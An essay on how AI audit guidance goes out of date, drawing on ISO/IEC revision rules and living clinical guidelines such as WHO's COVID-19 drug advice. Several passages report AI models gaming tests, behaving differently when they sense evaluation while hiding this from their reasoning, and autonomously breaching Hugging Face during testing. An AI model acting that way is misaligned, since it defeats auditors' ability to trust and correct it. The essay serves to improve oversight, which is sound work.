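# Keeping AI audit guidance up to date: living guidelines, versioned tests and rapid revision

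## What AI auditors need to know, and why it goes out of date

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria, with a reported conclusion. Auditors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and judge its systems and practices against applicable standards. Both tasks depend on access to non-public material, such as internal test results, incident reports, and versions of the model with the safeguards switched off.

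After three weeks of testing a model through its API (the interface through which other software sends it requests), an auditor might report finding no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding is limited to three weeks of testing, one form of access and one kind of harm, and it does not prove that the model is harmless.

The AI Assurance Levels, a four-level scale proposed in January 2026, rank audits by how much people can rely on their conclusions. The cyberattack finding belongs at the lowest level, where auditors work for a few weeks and accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. At the second level they spend months, read internal documents, interview staff and rerun a sample of the developer's own tests. The third level involves years of continuous access to everything the company does. The fourth is meant to detect deliberate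 deception, but nobody could carry out such an audit when the scale was proposed.

Even the three-week audit requires a lot of knowledge. Auditors have to decide what makes an attack "novel", how much help is too much, which tasks to set, and how hard to push the model before concluding that it can't do them. They rely on a body of knowledge, meaning the written criteria, methods and reference material that a competent auditor should know, rather than working this out each time. An audit finding goes out of date when the developer changes the model, and the remedy is another audit. Outdated guidance is a worse problem because auditors who follow it will repeat the mistake in the next audit.

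### Principles, criteria and tests

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) separates AI standards, which set out what systems and their vendors must do, from AI audit standards, which set out how auditors should work. To explain how this material goes out of date, it helps to divide it further into principles and process, criteria, and technical test methods.

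Principles and process cover independence, evidence and reporting. Once a profession has agreed on these rules, they can last for many years. For example, the rule that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result would have made sense to a financial auditor decades ago, and new AI models don't make it obsolete.

Criteria are the requirements or thresholds an auditor judges findings against. One criterion might be that a developer must not release a model that can break into a company network without human help unless certain safeguards are in place. A criterion like this goes out of date when models acquire abilities it doesn't cover, or when people find new uses for abilities the models already had. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used several instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed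 that a model that only produced text could not act as an agent, and no internal audit had tested for it. A criterion can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed. Manheim and colleagues point out that a model that poses no risk of misuse for bioterrorism today may pose one later because the biological design tools around it have improved.

The same authors think audit standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. They point to ChatGPT, which within a year moved to a new underlying model and then gained the ability to take in and generate images. They think an audit standard written for the original product would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023. Their judgement is persuasive, though it rests on product history rather than measurement.

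Technical test methods go out of date fastest, often within months. For example, a set of hacking exercises, along with the software that runs them and the scoring rules, stops being informative once most models score near the top. The same happens once the exercises leak into training data, since a high score may then reflect memory more than skill.

The layers also fail differently. A reader who knows about a new danger can see that a criterion omits it, but a worn-out test still produces a number, which may look reassuring.

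### How a standard ordinarily changes

The conventional way to keep a technical text current is to circulate a new draft to a committee, collect comments, hold a ballot, publish, and review the text some years later. The best-known version of this process is that of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. ISO shares a rulebook with its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO (2026) announced in a circular letter that a single, simplified edition of the rulebook would take effect on 5 October 2026, so the timetable below is close to the most modern form of the conventional process.

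A committee may decide to revise a standard at any time. The revision then goes through most of the same stages as a new standard, with the periods that ISO/IEC (2026) lay down:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Working draft | A working group of experts writes the text | No fixed period |
| Committee draft | National bodies on the committee comment | 8 weeks by default, 16 at most |
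| Preparing the enquiry draft | The secretariat compiles the comments, then submits the agreed text | Up to 4 weeks, then up to 16 |
| Enquiry vote | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Preparing the final draft | The secretariat revises the text, then the central office circulates it | Up to 16 weeks, then up to 12 |
| Final vote | National bodies accept or reject the text, with no further technical changes | 6 weeks |
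| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

To pass either vote, a draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. The committee must respond to every comment it receives.

The comment period and the two votes take only 26 weeks in total, but a single round from committee draft to publication would take 80 weeks, excluding the writing, if the secretariat and the central office used all the time allowed. A project has 36 months to reach the final vote, with one possible extension of up to 12 months, before the central office cancels it. Committees can go much faster, because a chair may skip the committee draft, and an enquiry draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. But they still have to hold the 12-week vote and get experts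 from many countries to agree on a text, so shortening the ballots would help less than one might expect.

Standards bodies currently review each standard at least once every five years in general, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service on AI standards. From May 2027, ISO will replace its systematic review with "stability dates", which mark the end of the period during which users can expect a document to stay the same. The committee may set this date at most five years ahead for a first edition, and up to 12 years ahead each time it confirms the document unchanged. These are maximums, and a committee working on AI could choose much shorter periods or bring a date forward, but a rule that allows 12 years between reviews was plainly not designed for language models.

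ISO/IEC have two quick procedures for urgent problems with a standard, but neither can be used to update an outdated test method. A correction may repair an error or ambiguity that could lead to wrong or unsafe use, but the rules expressly forbid using one to update outdated information. A clarification answers an urgent question from users such as testing laboratories, within four weeks of the responsible group accepting the question, but it may not change any requirement. So when a test method in an ISO standard stops working because models have improved, the committee has to amend or revise the standard, which requires votes.

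ISO and IEC standards are fixed texts by default, but the rules allow some other options. To meet an urgent market need, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which requires one eight-week ballot and a simple majority. It lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document. For a document that will need frequent modification, a committee can ask for a standing maintenance agency or keep the standard as a database.

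### Evaluators are already struggling

*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 24 July 2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. They often share a single API endpoint with other testers, and the developer caps the number of requests, so they hit the limit before they can finish a large evaluation. Larger tests also need more computing power, which has become more expensive.

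Tests can also go out of date. Many frontier models score highly on routine cybersecurity benchmarks, so these benchmarks are a poor measure of what the models can do. Cisco, the networking company, built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way of measuring them. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may simply be training on the test.

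Replacing an outdated test can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would need to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

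This testimony comes from people in the business, some of whom sell evaluations, and it doesn't measure how far testing has fallen behind. It also mixes two problems, limited access to models and outdated knowledge. Better guidance would not give a tester another week with the model or a higher cap on requests. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, attributes those limits to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Outgrown benchmarks are a problem of outdated knowledge. Chan raises another problem of this kind, which is that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

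A study by the AI lab Transluce shows how quickly that second kind of problem can defeat a method. Krywko described the experiment in a September 2026 article for Scientific American, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The researchers gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models that took the person for an AI lab employee generally answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically. Older models sometimes revealed this by stating in their written reasoning who they thought was asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do so.

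An audit manual for older models could sensibly have told auditors to search a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised it was being tested. An auditor who followed that advice today could find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model was behaving as it would for anyone else. There is no agreed replacement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt doubts that random sampling is enough, because it doesn't let auditors anticipate problems.

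The principles and process of AI auditing are also unsettled, though they should be the stable part. Krywko reported that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit entails. Days earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Chiodo objected that auditors who have a desk and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. He also argued that access to documents is of little use without access to staff. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and critics distrusted that as well. AI auditors are now debating independence, which financial auditors have long argued about and have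 rules for.

Events can also make guidance on the audit process out of date. Much outside testing happens shortly before a model's public release, on the assumption that the danger begins at release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, has argued that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, guidance that schedules the audit just before release schedules it too late, however good the tests are.

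### A text that stays still, or one that keeps up

AI audit guidance should not simply change as often as the models do, because people have good reasons to want stable standards. ISO/IEC justify the stability date on the grounds that users should be able to rely on a document without unforeseen changes. The slow steps in the table also give people affected by a rule a chance to object to it, which is a large part of why anyone accepts the result.

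If auditors replace a test with a harder one in June, a developer audited in March and another audited in September can get the same score with very different models, and readers can't tell from the reports which model is safer. A company that spent the spring preparing for the old test can fairly complain, and a regulator who wants to penalise a failure has to show which version of the guidance applied on the day. Auditors also need time to learn a method before they can apply it consistently. If the guidance changes every few weeks, some will use an outdated version without knowing it, and developers will have an incentive to look for an auditor whose version suits them.

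Updating each layer of guidance at its own speed, with the principles in a slow document and the tests in a fast one, surely helps, but the layers are not independent. If a criterion forbids the release of any model that passes a certain set of hacking exercises, replacing the exercises also changes the criterion, perhaps without a vote. A criterion that mentions no test will last longer, but two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a model meets it.

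Some publishers of AI standards already revise them quarterly, and fields from medicine to computer security have spent years maintaining guidance that needs updating more often than every five years. Can any such process change audit guidance fast enough to keep the tests informative, while auditors, developers and regulators still know which version they are using and have reason to accept it?

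## Living clinical guidelines: revising one recommendation at a time

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations on how to treat patients. Each recommendation should rest on a systematic review, in which researchers look for every study on a question, judge its quality and summarise the results. The advice is only as current as the last search for studies. Guideline makers have usually updated the whole document every few years. Some recommendations then stay out of date for years, while the panel spends time on others where nothing has changed. Updating the whole document more often shortens the delays but takes up more of the panel's time with recommendations that don't need revising.

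*Living systematic reviews* (Akl, Meerpohl and colleagues, 2017) proposed living guidelines, which adapt the usual development process so that a panel can update each recommendation as soon as relevant new evidence appears. The recommendation becomes the unit of update, meaning the smallest part of a document that its makers can revise and reissue separately. A panel can change its advice on one drug without reopening its advice on the others, and the usual standards for reviewing evidence still apply.

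El Mikati, Khabsa and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for the Development of Living Practice Guidelines in Health Care*, kept the individual recommendation as the unit of update. They reviewed methods papers, handbooks and existing living guidelines, then refined their framework with 51 people with guideline experience. The framework covers starting, maintaining and retiring a living recommendation, but gives little practical detail on how to do so.

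The weak part of the 2017 definition was the requirement to update "as soon as" evidence appears. Holger Schünemann, who worked on both papers, later called this too simple, if not naive. Much new evidence is poor or would change nothing, and trial researchers often didn't share their data or measure the outcomes that panels needed. The newer definition in *Living guidelines* (Schünemann, 2023) requires a process that takes account of "potentially consequential evidence" when it becomes available or shortly afterwards. A panel can therefore postpone reviewing a small study that agrees with its existing advice.

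### How the process works

In *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022), the Australian Living Evidence Consortium, a partnership of clinical, consumer and research groups, sets three conditions for keeping a recommendation living. The question must matter for decisions, the existing evidence must leave real uncertainty, and researchers must be likely to produce new evidence. Recommendations that fail any of these conditions can stay static within the same guideline.

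The World Health Organization (WHO) had to make this choice for 177 recommendations on maternal and newborn health. Vogel, Dowswell and colleagues (2019) describe the process in *Developing and applying a 'living guidelines' approach to WHO recommendations*. A group of 124 people rated the questions while a technical group counted new trials. A steering group then reviewed the list over two days and chose 36 priorities, six of them new questions. WHO had updated its advice on calcium supplements in pregnancy four times in ten years. But it regarded the question of magnesium sulfate for preventing eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as closed because a trial of over 10,000 women had largely settled it and another would be unethical.

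Some recommendations have to be kept up to date together. If the advice to give a treatment depends on the result of a diagnostic test, Akl and colleagues want the recommendations on both the treatment and the test to be living. The same would apply to an AI audit criterion and the particular set of hacking exercises it depends on.

Guideline groups don't always apply the three conditions strictly. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* reports a survey of the group behind Australia's living stroke guidelines. Only 16% of assessments found that a topic met all three conditions, but 86% favoured continuing to update the topic.

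**Searching and screening.** The consortium's working standard is to search for new studies every three months and to consider and publish updated recommendations every six. During the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, its members searched daily and held weekly panel meetings. Ideally, two reviewers independently check each study against criteria for the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes. Teams short of staff may have the second reviewer check only the studies the first rejected, or use software for part of the work.

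To update the evidence review, the reviewers extract the new results, assess them for bias and usually add them to a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies. They then update the summary tables for the panel. Repeating a meta-analysis raises the risk that a chance finding will look like a real effect. Akl and colleagues worry that a panel might change its advice because of such a finding, then have to change it back and lose its readers' trust. Statisticians disagree about whether to correct for the repeated analyses.

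**Applying triggers.** A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that starts the review of an item. The consortium describes several kinds:

- New studies reach a minimum number of participants or events.
- The pooled estimate becomes precise enough to affect the decision.
- The certainty of the evidence changes.
- The effect reaches a size that the panel has already called important, such as 20 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

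Panels should agree on the triggers for a revision before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to act on the studies they like. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) suggests putting less important studies on a surveillance list. Its *Living evidence and guidelines* advises telling users that such a study exists and that the developers intend to add it later. Triggers can also include events such as a change in a drug's price or a new variant of a virus.

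In the process Schünemann described, the chairs first decide whether to take the matter further. The panel then votes on whether the evidence is consequential, and reopens the recommendation if more than half agree. The panel may still decide not to change it.

Recruiting a panel of experts, checking their conflicts of interest and finding a meeting date can take a long time, so Akl and colleagues propose an "on-call" panel whose members agree beforehand to meet at short notice. They suggest recruiting extra peer reviewers in the same way. Members will leave, so the organisers also need a way to train replacements and preserve what the group has learned.

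Approval can use up the time saved by revising one recommendation at a time. WHO's Guidelines Review Committee must approve both the plan for a guideline and the final text. NHMRC requires outside groups to resubmit a guideline for approval if they change its recommendations. The consortium lets the panel sign off changes directly, but outsiders have more chance to object when there is a consultation.

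The consortium suggests numbering guidelines like software. A guideline would go from version 1.0 to 2.0 when a recommendation is added or an existing one changes in strength or direction, and might then go to 2.1 after a new search that changes nothing. A change record lists the differences between versions. NHMRC's *Updating* (2024) also has each recommendation include the date of its last evidence review, even if its wording stayed the same. Akl and colleagues want readers to have access to earlier versions, including the evidence tables and the panel's declared interests.

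**Ending living status.** When one of the three conditions no longer holds, the recommendation can return to an ordinary update schedule. The consortium asks developers to announce this, give the dates during which the recommendation was living and explain how they will update it afterwards. Without the announcement, readers could mistake an abandoned recommendation for one that the latest search had confirmed. A living recommendation can also go a long time without being rewritten. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* reports a median survival of 739 days.

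### Living guidelines and quick guidelines

A scheduled update starts because a date has arrived, whereas continuous surveillance and triggers drive a living guideline. Neither is the same as guidance that an organisation produces quickly in an emergency. WHO gives these development times and shelf lives for its guideline types:

| Type | Evidence | Time to develop | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
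| Standard | Full systematic review | 6 months to 2 years | Up to 5 years, less if new evidence appears |
| Living | Full systematic review or rapid review | 3 months to 2 years | Continuous updating |
| Rapid advice | Rapid review | 1 to 3 months | 3 to 6 months |
| Emergency interim | Rapid review, expert opinion or both | Days to weeks | 3 to 6 months |

WHO also has consolidated guidelines, which may gather existing recommendations alongside new ones and have the same time limits as standard guidelines.

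The table shows that a living guideline can take two years to create, but revisions are faster because the panel and evidence review already exist. Rapid advice is faster to produce because it covers a narrower question and uses a shortened review, so it soon needs to be confirmed or replaced. Emergency interim guidance can rest on expert opinion alone. WHO (2026) lists a recent example on using the licensed Ebola vaccine in outbreaks of the related Bundibugyo virus, first published in May 2026 and updated in August.

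Akl and colleagues assumed that a living guideline would build on an existing high-quality guideline. AI auditing has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so there is little to convert. The consortium does allow groups to create living guidelines from scratch, but the first edition would still need work that later updates could reuse. Auditors who need advice within weeks would probably have to start with something closer to WHO's interim guidance, clearly labelled as interim.

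### Remdesivir in WHO's COVID-19 guideline

WHO published the first version of its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs on 2 September 2020, with advice on corticosteroids. It then turned to remdesivir, an antiviral drug. On 15 October, WHO released interim results from Solidarity, its large randomised trial. *Remdesivir in treating hospitalized patients with COVID-19* reports death rates of 12.5% among the 2,750 patients assigned to remdesivir and 12.7% in the control group.

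The second version followed on 20 November, 36 days after those results. In it, WHO conditionally recommended against remdesivir for patients in hospital, the medical journal BMJ reported in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*. This was quick compared with ordinary guidelines, but slower than the four weeks from evidence to publication that some groups were aiming for, according to McMaster Health Forum's *Living guidelines*. The forum named peer review and the publication process as one cause of delay.

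WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) lists 14 earlier versions and their dates. Four of them show how the advice on remdesivir changed:

| Version | Date | Advice on remdesivir |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 November 2020 | Conditional recommendation against, for patients in hospital |
| 10 | 22 April 2022 | Conditional recommendation for, in non-severe illness with the highest risk of hospital admission |
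| 12 | 16 September 2022 | Conditional recommendation for in severe illness, and against in critical illness |
| 14 | 10 November 2023 | In non-severe illness, an alternative at high risk if the preferred drug is unavailable; suggestion against at moderate risk |

The April 2022 change extended the advice to people who were not yet seriously ill. EMJ, a medical publisher, reported that WHO's new antiviral recommendations reflected important reductions in hospital admissions, with little or no effect on deaths.

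In September 2022 the panel split its 2020 recommendation for hospital patients into one for severe illness and one for critical illness. WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2022) explains that the panel had added new trial data to an earlier subgroup analysis. It now saw a modest benefit for patients with severe illness, such as those with low blood oxygen, but not for the critically ill, who need life support. WHO had updated only four of the 14 drug sections in that version that month. The section on hydroxychloroquine dated from December 2020.

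The 2023 changes depended partly on a value judgement. Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2020), who updated their BMJ article under its original citation, report that the panel first set 6 percentage points as the smallest cut in the risk of hospital admission that would matter to patients. In version 14 the panel lowered this threshold to 1.5 points, because admissions had become rarer, more drugs were available and doctors were more confident of their safety. It also estimated that moderate-risk patients had a 3% chance of admission, so no drug could have met the old threshold for them, but one that halved their risk would just meet the new one. In *Therapeutics and COVID-19 (Living Guideline, 10 November 2023)* (2023), WHO still advised against remdesivir for these patients because it judged that the potential harms outweighed the limited benefits.

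### Certainty and strength

WHO's panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which assesses certainty and strength separately. Certainty is how confident the panel is in the estimated effects, rated very low, low, moderate or high. Strength is how firmly the panel recommends for or against an option. A strong recommendation suits nearly everyone in the group concerned, while a conditional one depends more on circumstances and preferences.

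Evidence from randomised trials usually starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, or indirect evidence, for example from a different kind of patient. To decide how strong a recommendation should be, the panel also considers the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, cost, fairness, and whether people can and will follow the advice.

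High certainty doesn't guarantee a strong recommendation, and panels can interpret similar evidence differently. *Key summary of German national treatment guidance for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* pooled four trials with 7,142 patients and found, with moderate certainty, no significant effect of remdesivir on deaths. It recommended neither for nor against the drug in patients who needed oxygen but not ventilation. *The II Brazilian Guidelines for the pharmacological treatment of patients* acknowledged lower mortality among patients on low-flow oxygen in the Solidarity trial, but kept a conditional recommendation against the drug because of its high cost and uncertainty about the size of the benefit.

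WHO's revision of its advice on two COVID-19 antibody drugs, sotrovimab and casirivimab-imdevimab, is a more useful example for AI auditing. In September 2022 the panel replaced its conditional recommendations for these drugs with strong recommendations against them, because laboratory data showed that they neutralised the variants then in circulation much less well. The panel agreed that an antibody that did not neutralise the virus in the laboratory was very unlikely to help a patient. But it still wanted clinical trials before accepting that a new antibody worked, even if that antibody neutralised the virus in the laboratory.

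### A GRADE recommendation for AI auditors

Suppose an audit manual contains this recommendation: "Search the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. If there are none, treat its behaviour in the test as typical." To apply GRADE, a panel would have to specify the models, the alternative method and the outcome that matters, in this case whether auditors reach the right conclusion. It would also have to split the recommendation, because searching the reasoning and treating the behaviour as typical when the search finds nothing are separate actions.

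The Transluce experiment offers some evidence, as does Steinhardt's report that newer models no longer write down their guesses about who is asking. Researchers can easily randomise prompts like Transluce's. The audit advice still needs a trial that compares audits with and without the search, on cases where the right answer is known.

A panel could reasonably make a conditional recommendation, with low certainty, to search a model's reasoning for statements such as "this looks like a test", because the search takes little effort and finding such a statement is useful to the auditor. But the panel should strongly recommend against treating an empty search as reassurance, because doing so could lead a regulator to trust a dangerous model. As with the antibodies, evidence that a method has stopped working can be enough to withdraw it, while a replacement that has shown promise in a demonstration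 would need further testing.

So the separation of certainty from strength carries over well. I am less convinced by the certainty scale.

The scale was built around trials in patients, whose bodies change little from year to year. Evidence about one generation of models becomes indirect when the next arrives, so a panel that applied the rules strictly might rate nearly every test method low or very low, and auditors would learn little about which methods are better supported. A panel rating AI audit methods would need to give credit for other strengths, such as finding faults that researchers have deliberately planted in current models, or producing the same result when an independent team repeats the test.

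The panel would also have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one dangerous model. WHO had to make a similar judgement without data on what patients valued, so it polled its panel members, as *Therapeutics for COVID-19* describes. Developers, regulators and the public would probably disagree more sharply about false alarms than doctors and patients do about hospital admissions. If the panel published its threshold, they could at least see what they disagreed about, and the panel could change it openly, as WHO did in 2023.

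A suitable trigger for reopening the advice on written reasoning would be a controlled experiment in which a newly released model behaves differently when it appears to be under test but never mentions the test in its reasoning. One careful result of this kind should be enough, without a pooled analysis of several studies.

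## How long recommendations stay valid, and what it costs to maintain them

A panel deciding how often to check its advice needs to know how long such advice usually stays valid. Medical researchers have estimated this with survival analysis, the statistics they use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. They measure the time until a guideline or a single recommendation meets a chosen definition of being out of date.

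How long recommendations appear to stay valid depends heavily on the definition of "out of date". Some researchers count a recommendation as out of date once a study appears that ought to change it, even if nobody has changed it yet. Others wait until the publisher revises or withdraws it. The second definition is easier to apply, but the result depends on how hard the publisher looks for problems. If a publisher never revised or withdrew anything, its recommendations would appear to stay valid forever.

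Most studies end while some items are still valid. Researchers call these items censored, and count them for as long as they were under observation. Suppose a study follows ten recommendations, and two go out of date six months after publication, so 80% survive. Three others are only nine months old when the study ends. Of the five still under observation, one goes out of date at 12 months, so 80% of those survive. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies 0.8 by 0.8 to estimate a one-year survival of 64%. It assumes that the three censored items would have gone out of date at the same rate as the others. Leaving them out would give 57%, and treating them as valid for the full year would give 70%.

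The median lifetime is the age at which estimated survival falls to 50%. It makes a poor review date because by then half the items have failed.

### What the survival studies found

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001) examined 17 American guidelines still in circulation. They surveyed the experts who had written them, 71% of whom replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid; the researchers could reach no conclusion about the last. They estimated that a tenth of the guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.6) and half after 5.8 years. They advised reassessing guidelines every three years, a rule that *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*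 traces to the lower end of the confidence interval.

These figures describe whole guidelines, which go out of date sooner than most of their recommendations. AHRQ (2002), the agency that had published the 17 guidelines, listed a guideline for withdrawal if new evidence cast doubt on even one key recommendation. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* mentions a heart failure guideline with 37 recommendations. If each independently had a 2% chance of going out of date in a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.98³⁷, or about 53%.

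*A practical guide to living evidence* (Allida, Hackett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 113 individual recommendations sampled from four Spanish guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke prevention and childhood obesity. The researchers looked for new studies about four years after the original searches. They judged that 25 recommendations needed updating, but the new evidence reversed the direction of only one. An estimated 78% were still valid after four years, so the study was too short to estimate the median time before a recommendation goes out of date. The clinical experts and the methodologist also agreed poorly on which new studies were important enough to prompt an update. A panel that relies on expert judgement to decide when to update may therefore get a different answer from each expert.

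Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 evidence reviews of the kind that guidelines rest on, covering drugs, devices and procedures, and looked for signals that a review needed updating. One signal was a change of at least 50% in the size of a main effect. Another was a new "pivotal" trial whose findings differed substantially from the review's. A trial counted as pivotal if it was at least three times the size of the previous largest trial or was published in any of five leading medical journals.

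The median time to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews had one within two years of publication, and 7% already had one when they were published. Reviews on heart disease were about 2.7 times as likely as others to get a signal at any given time. Slow publication was part of the problem, since a typical review appeared in the index 1.4 years after its last search. Only 4% had a signal within one year of that search. The date of the last search is therefore a better guide to how current a review is than its publication date.

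| What researchers followed | What counted as the end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 American guidelines | New evidence called for an update | Half out of date after 5.8 years |
| 100 systematic reviews | A signal for updating | Median 5.5 years |
| 113 Spanish recommendations | Publication of a study that could prompt an update | 78% valid after 4 years |
| Ordinary NICE guidelines | The guideline was no longer up to date | 86% valid after 3 years, median 5 years |
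| 1,182 NICE COVID-19 recommendations | NICE published an update or withdrew the advice | Median 2 years |

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for the health service in England. The last row comes from its living guidelines on COVID-19, and the short median in that row needs some explanation.

### NICE's COVID-19 recommendations

NICE maintained 26 living guidelines on COVID-19. Staff searched for new evidence every week and checked on relevant trials every month. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* covers the period from March 2020 to August 2022, and treats each revised recommendation as a new one. The median of 739 days hides large differences:

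| Kind of recommendation | Number | Median lifetime in days |
|---|---|---|
| Drug treatments | 205 | 335 |
| Other treatments | 80 | 775 |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 368 |
| Patient experience | 110 | 733 |
| Organisation of services | 620 | 739 |

A quarter of the drug recommendations lasted 161 days or less. Across all types of recommendation, those based on quantitative studies lasted a median of 321 days, compared with 739 days for those based on committee consensus.

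More than half the recommendations in the sample concerned the organisation of services, and NICE often ended these by withdrawing them. The values 739, 775 and 781 days recur in the results, which suggests that NICE ended many recommendations in batches as it withdrew or merged whole guidelines. If so, the overall median partly reflects when NICE closed down its emergency guidance. The figure for drugs is probably a better guide to how long technical advice lasts in a fast-moving field. The 163 minor changes, such as repairing a link or clarifying a sentence, came sooner, after a median of 100 days, often because users had written in.

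NICE took an average of 29 days from the trigger for an update to publication or withdrawal. It could reuse data from other organisations and call on a standing panel of experts. The 29 days don't include the time before NICE noticed the evidence, or the time doctors took to change their practice. The researchers did not study the effect on medical practice or patients.

### Workload and cost

The fullest account of the workload comes from Australia's living stroke guidelines, which contain about 300 recommendations. Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, surveyed the people who produced and used the guidelines, and interviewed 29. Of the 41 producers who answered a question about workload, 23 said the living process had increased it. Four who said it had fallen explained that each update was now smaller. Producers also complained that they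 couldn't predict when work would arrive. Many of them were volunteers, which the researchers saw as a threat to keeping the guidelines going.

Wiles and colleagues did not measure whether panel members tired of the work. Of those who answered their survey, 83% rated the experience as good or excellent, but only 50 of the 146 people invited answered any question, and anyone who was worn out would have had little reason to respond. The survey also took place in October 2020, only about two years after the pilot began. We still don't know whether a volunteer panel can last ten years.

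The Stroke Foundation, which runs the stroke guidelines, estimated that keeping them living would cost about the same as updating them every five years, Allida and colleagues report. That figure is modelled by the organisation doing the work, and one of the paper's co-authors manages the foundation's stroke services. Even if the totals match, a living guideline needs money every year, and the government grant for the stroke pilot lasted three years. *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension in Pregnancy Guideline 2023* reports that the guideline group also wanted a living approach but lacked lasting funds for the software and specialists.

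Estimates of the benefits are much larger but rest on much weaker evidence. Allida and colleagues cite an economic model in which updating advice promptly was worth AU$292 million for a nursing protocol for stroke and AU$944 million for a class of diabetes drugs. The figures come from a budget submission by the Australian Living Evidence Consortium, which promotes living guidelines. Both cases also start from evidence that changed practice, so they show what a delay can cost when an update matters, but not the value of the many updates that change no advice.

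There is even less evidence from poorer countries. *Barriers to and facilitators of living guidelines use in low-income and middle-income countries* (Meteku, Quigley and colleagues, 2024) found 21 relevant studies, 15 of them WHO reports. None explained what helped or hindered use of the guidelines.

### Can users follow the changes?

In a survey of Australian users of the stroke guidelines by Wiles and colleagues, 69% said they trusted the living version more than the earlier static versions, and 66% said they were more likely to follow it. But only 178 people answered, about 1% of the mailing list, and they were probably among the keenest readers.

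Online visitors to the guidelines rose from 16,517 in 2016 to 53,154 in 2020. Some of that increase came before the living process started. Page views quadrupled in the three months after the foundation released its last static edition in September 2017. There was also no comparison with a guideline that stayed static.

The foundation labels recommendations as "New" or "Updated" and sends monthly emails to more than 18,000 people. This tells users that something has changed, but the evaluation did not test whether they knew the current advice. A simple test would be to ask a sample of doctors, a month after a change, what they would now do for a particular patient. Giving AI auditors a similar test on a revised method would be much more informative than asking whether they trust the manual.

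Researchers have not settled how to judge the quality of living guidelines. Little, Bennett and colleagues described an appraisal of 22 guidelines that appeared to be living in *International collaboration to increase efficiency of updating evidence syntheses to support guidelines*. Reviewers would score them with AGREE II and AGREE-REX, two standard checklists for guidelines and their recommendations, and report what the checklists missed. The work was still in progress, and the presentation gave no scores. For now, the label "living" describes how a guideline is maintained and doesn't guarantee better advice.

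### Is faster updating better?

The survival studies give good reasons to update faster. A five-year cycle leaves a large minority of recommendations out of date, and readers can't tell which ones. WHO could not have waited for a scheduled review to withdraw its advice on COVID-19 antibodies once new variants had made them useless.

The main danger is acting on early results that don't hold up. Positive results are often published sooner than negative ones, so early studies of a treatment tend to overstate its benefits. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials in critically ill patients* looked at treatments that had reduced deaths in a trial at one hospital. Guidelines cited 13 such trials that researchers later followed up with larger trials at several hospitals. The guidelines initially recommended or suggested seven of the treatments. Current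 guidelines no longer support two of the seven. They still suggest the other five, even though the larger trials found no effect on deaths.

A panel that reviews its advice continuously may also correct its mistakes sooner, but the five suggestions that remained show that contrary evidence doesn't automatically remove advice. Some may have deserved to stay because of benefits other than survival. A panel can reduce the risk by labelling advice as provisional until the first large confirmatory trial, and reviewing it when that trial's results come out. An AI audit manual could likewise describe a new method straight away but mark it as provisional until an independent team has repeated the result.

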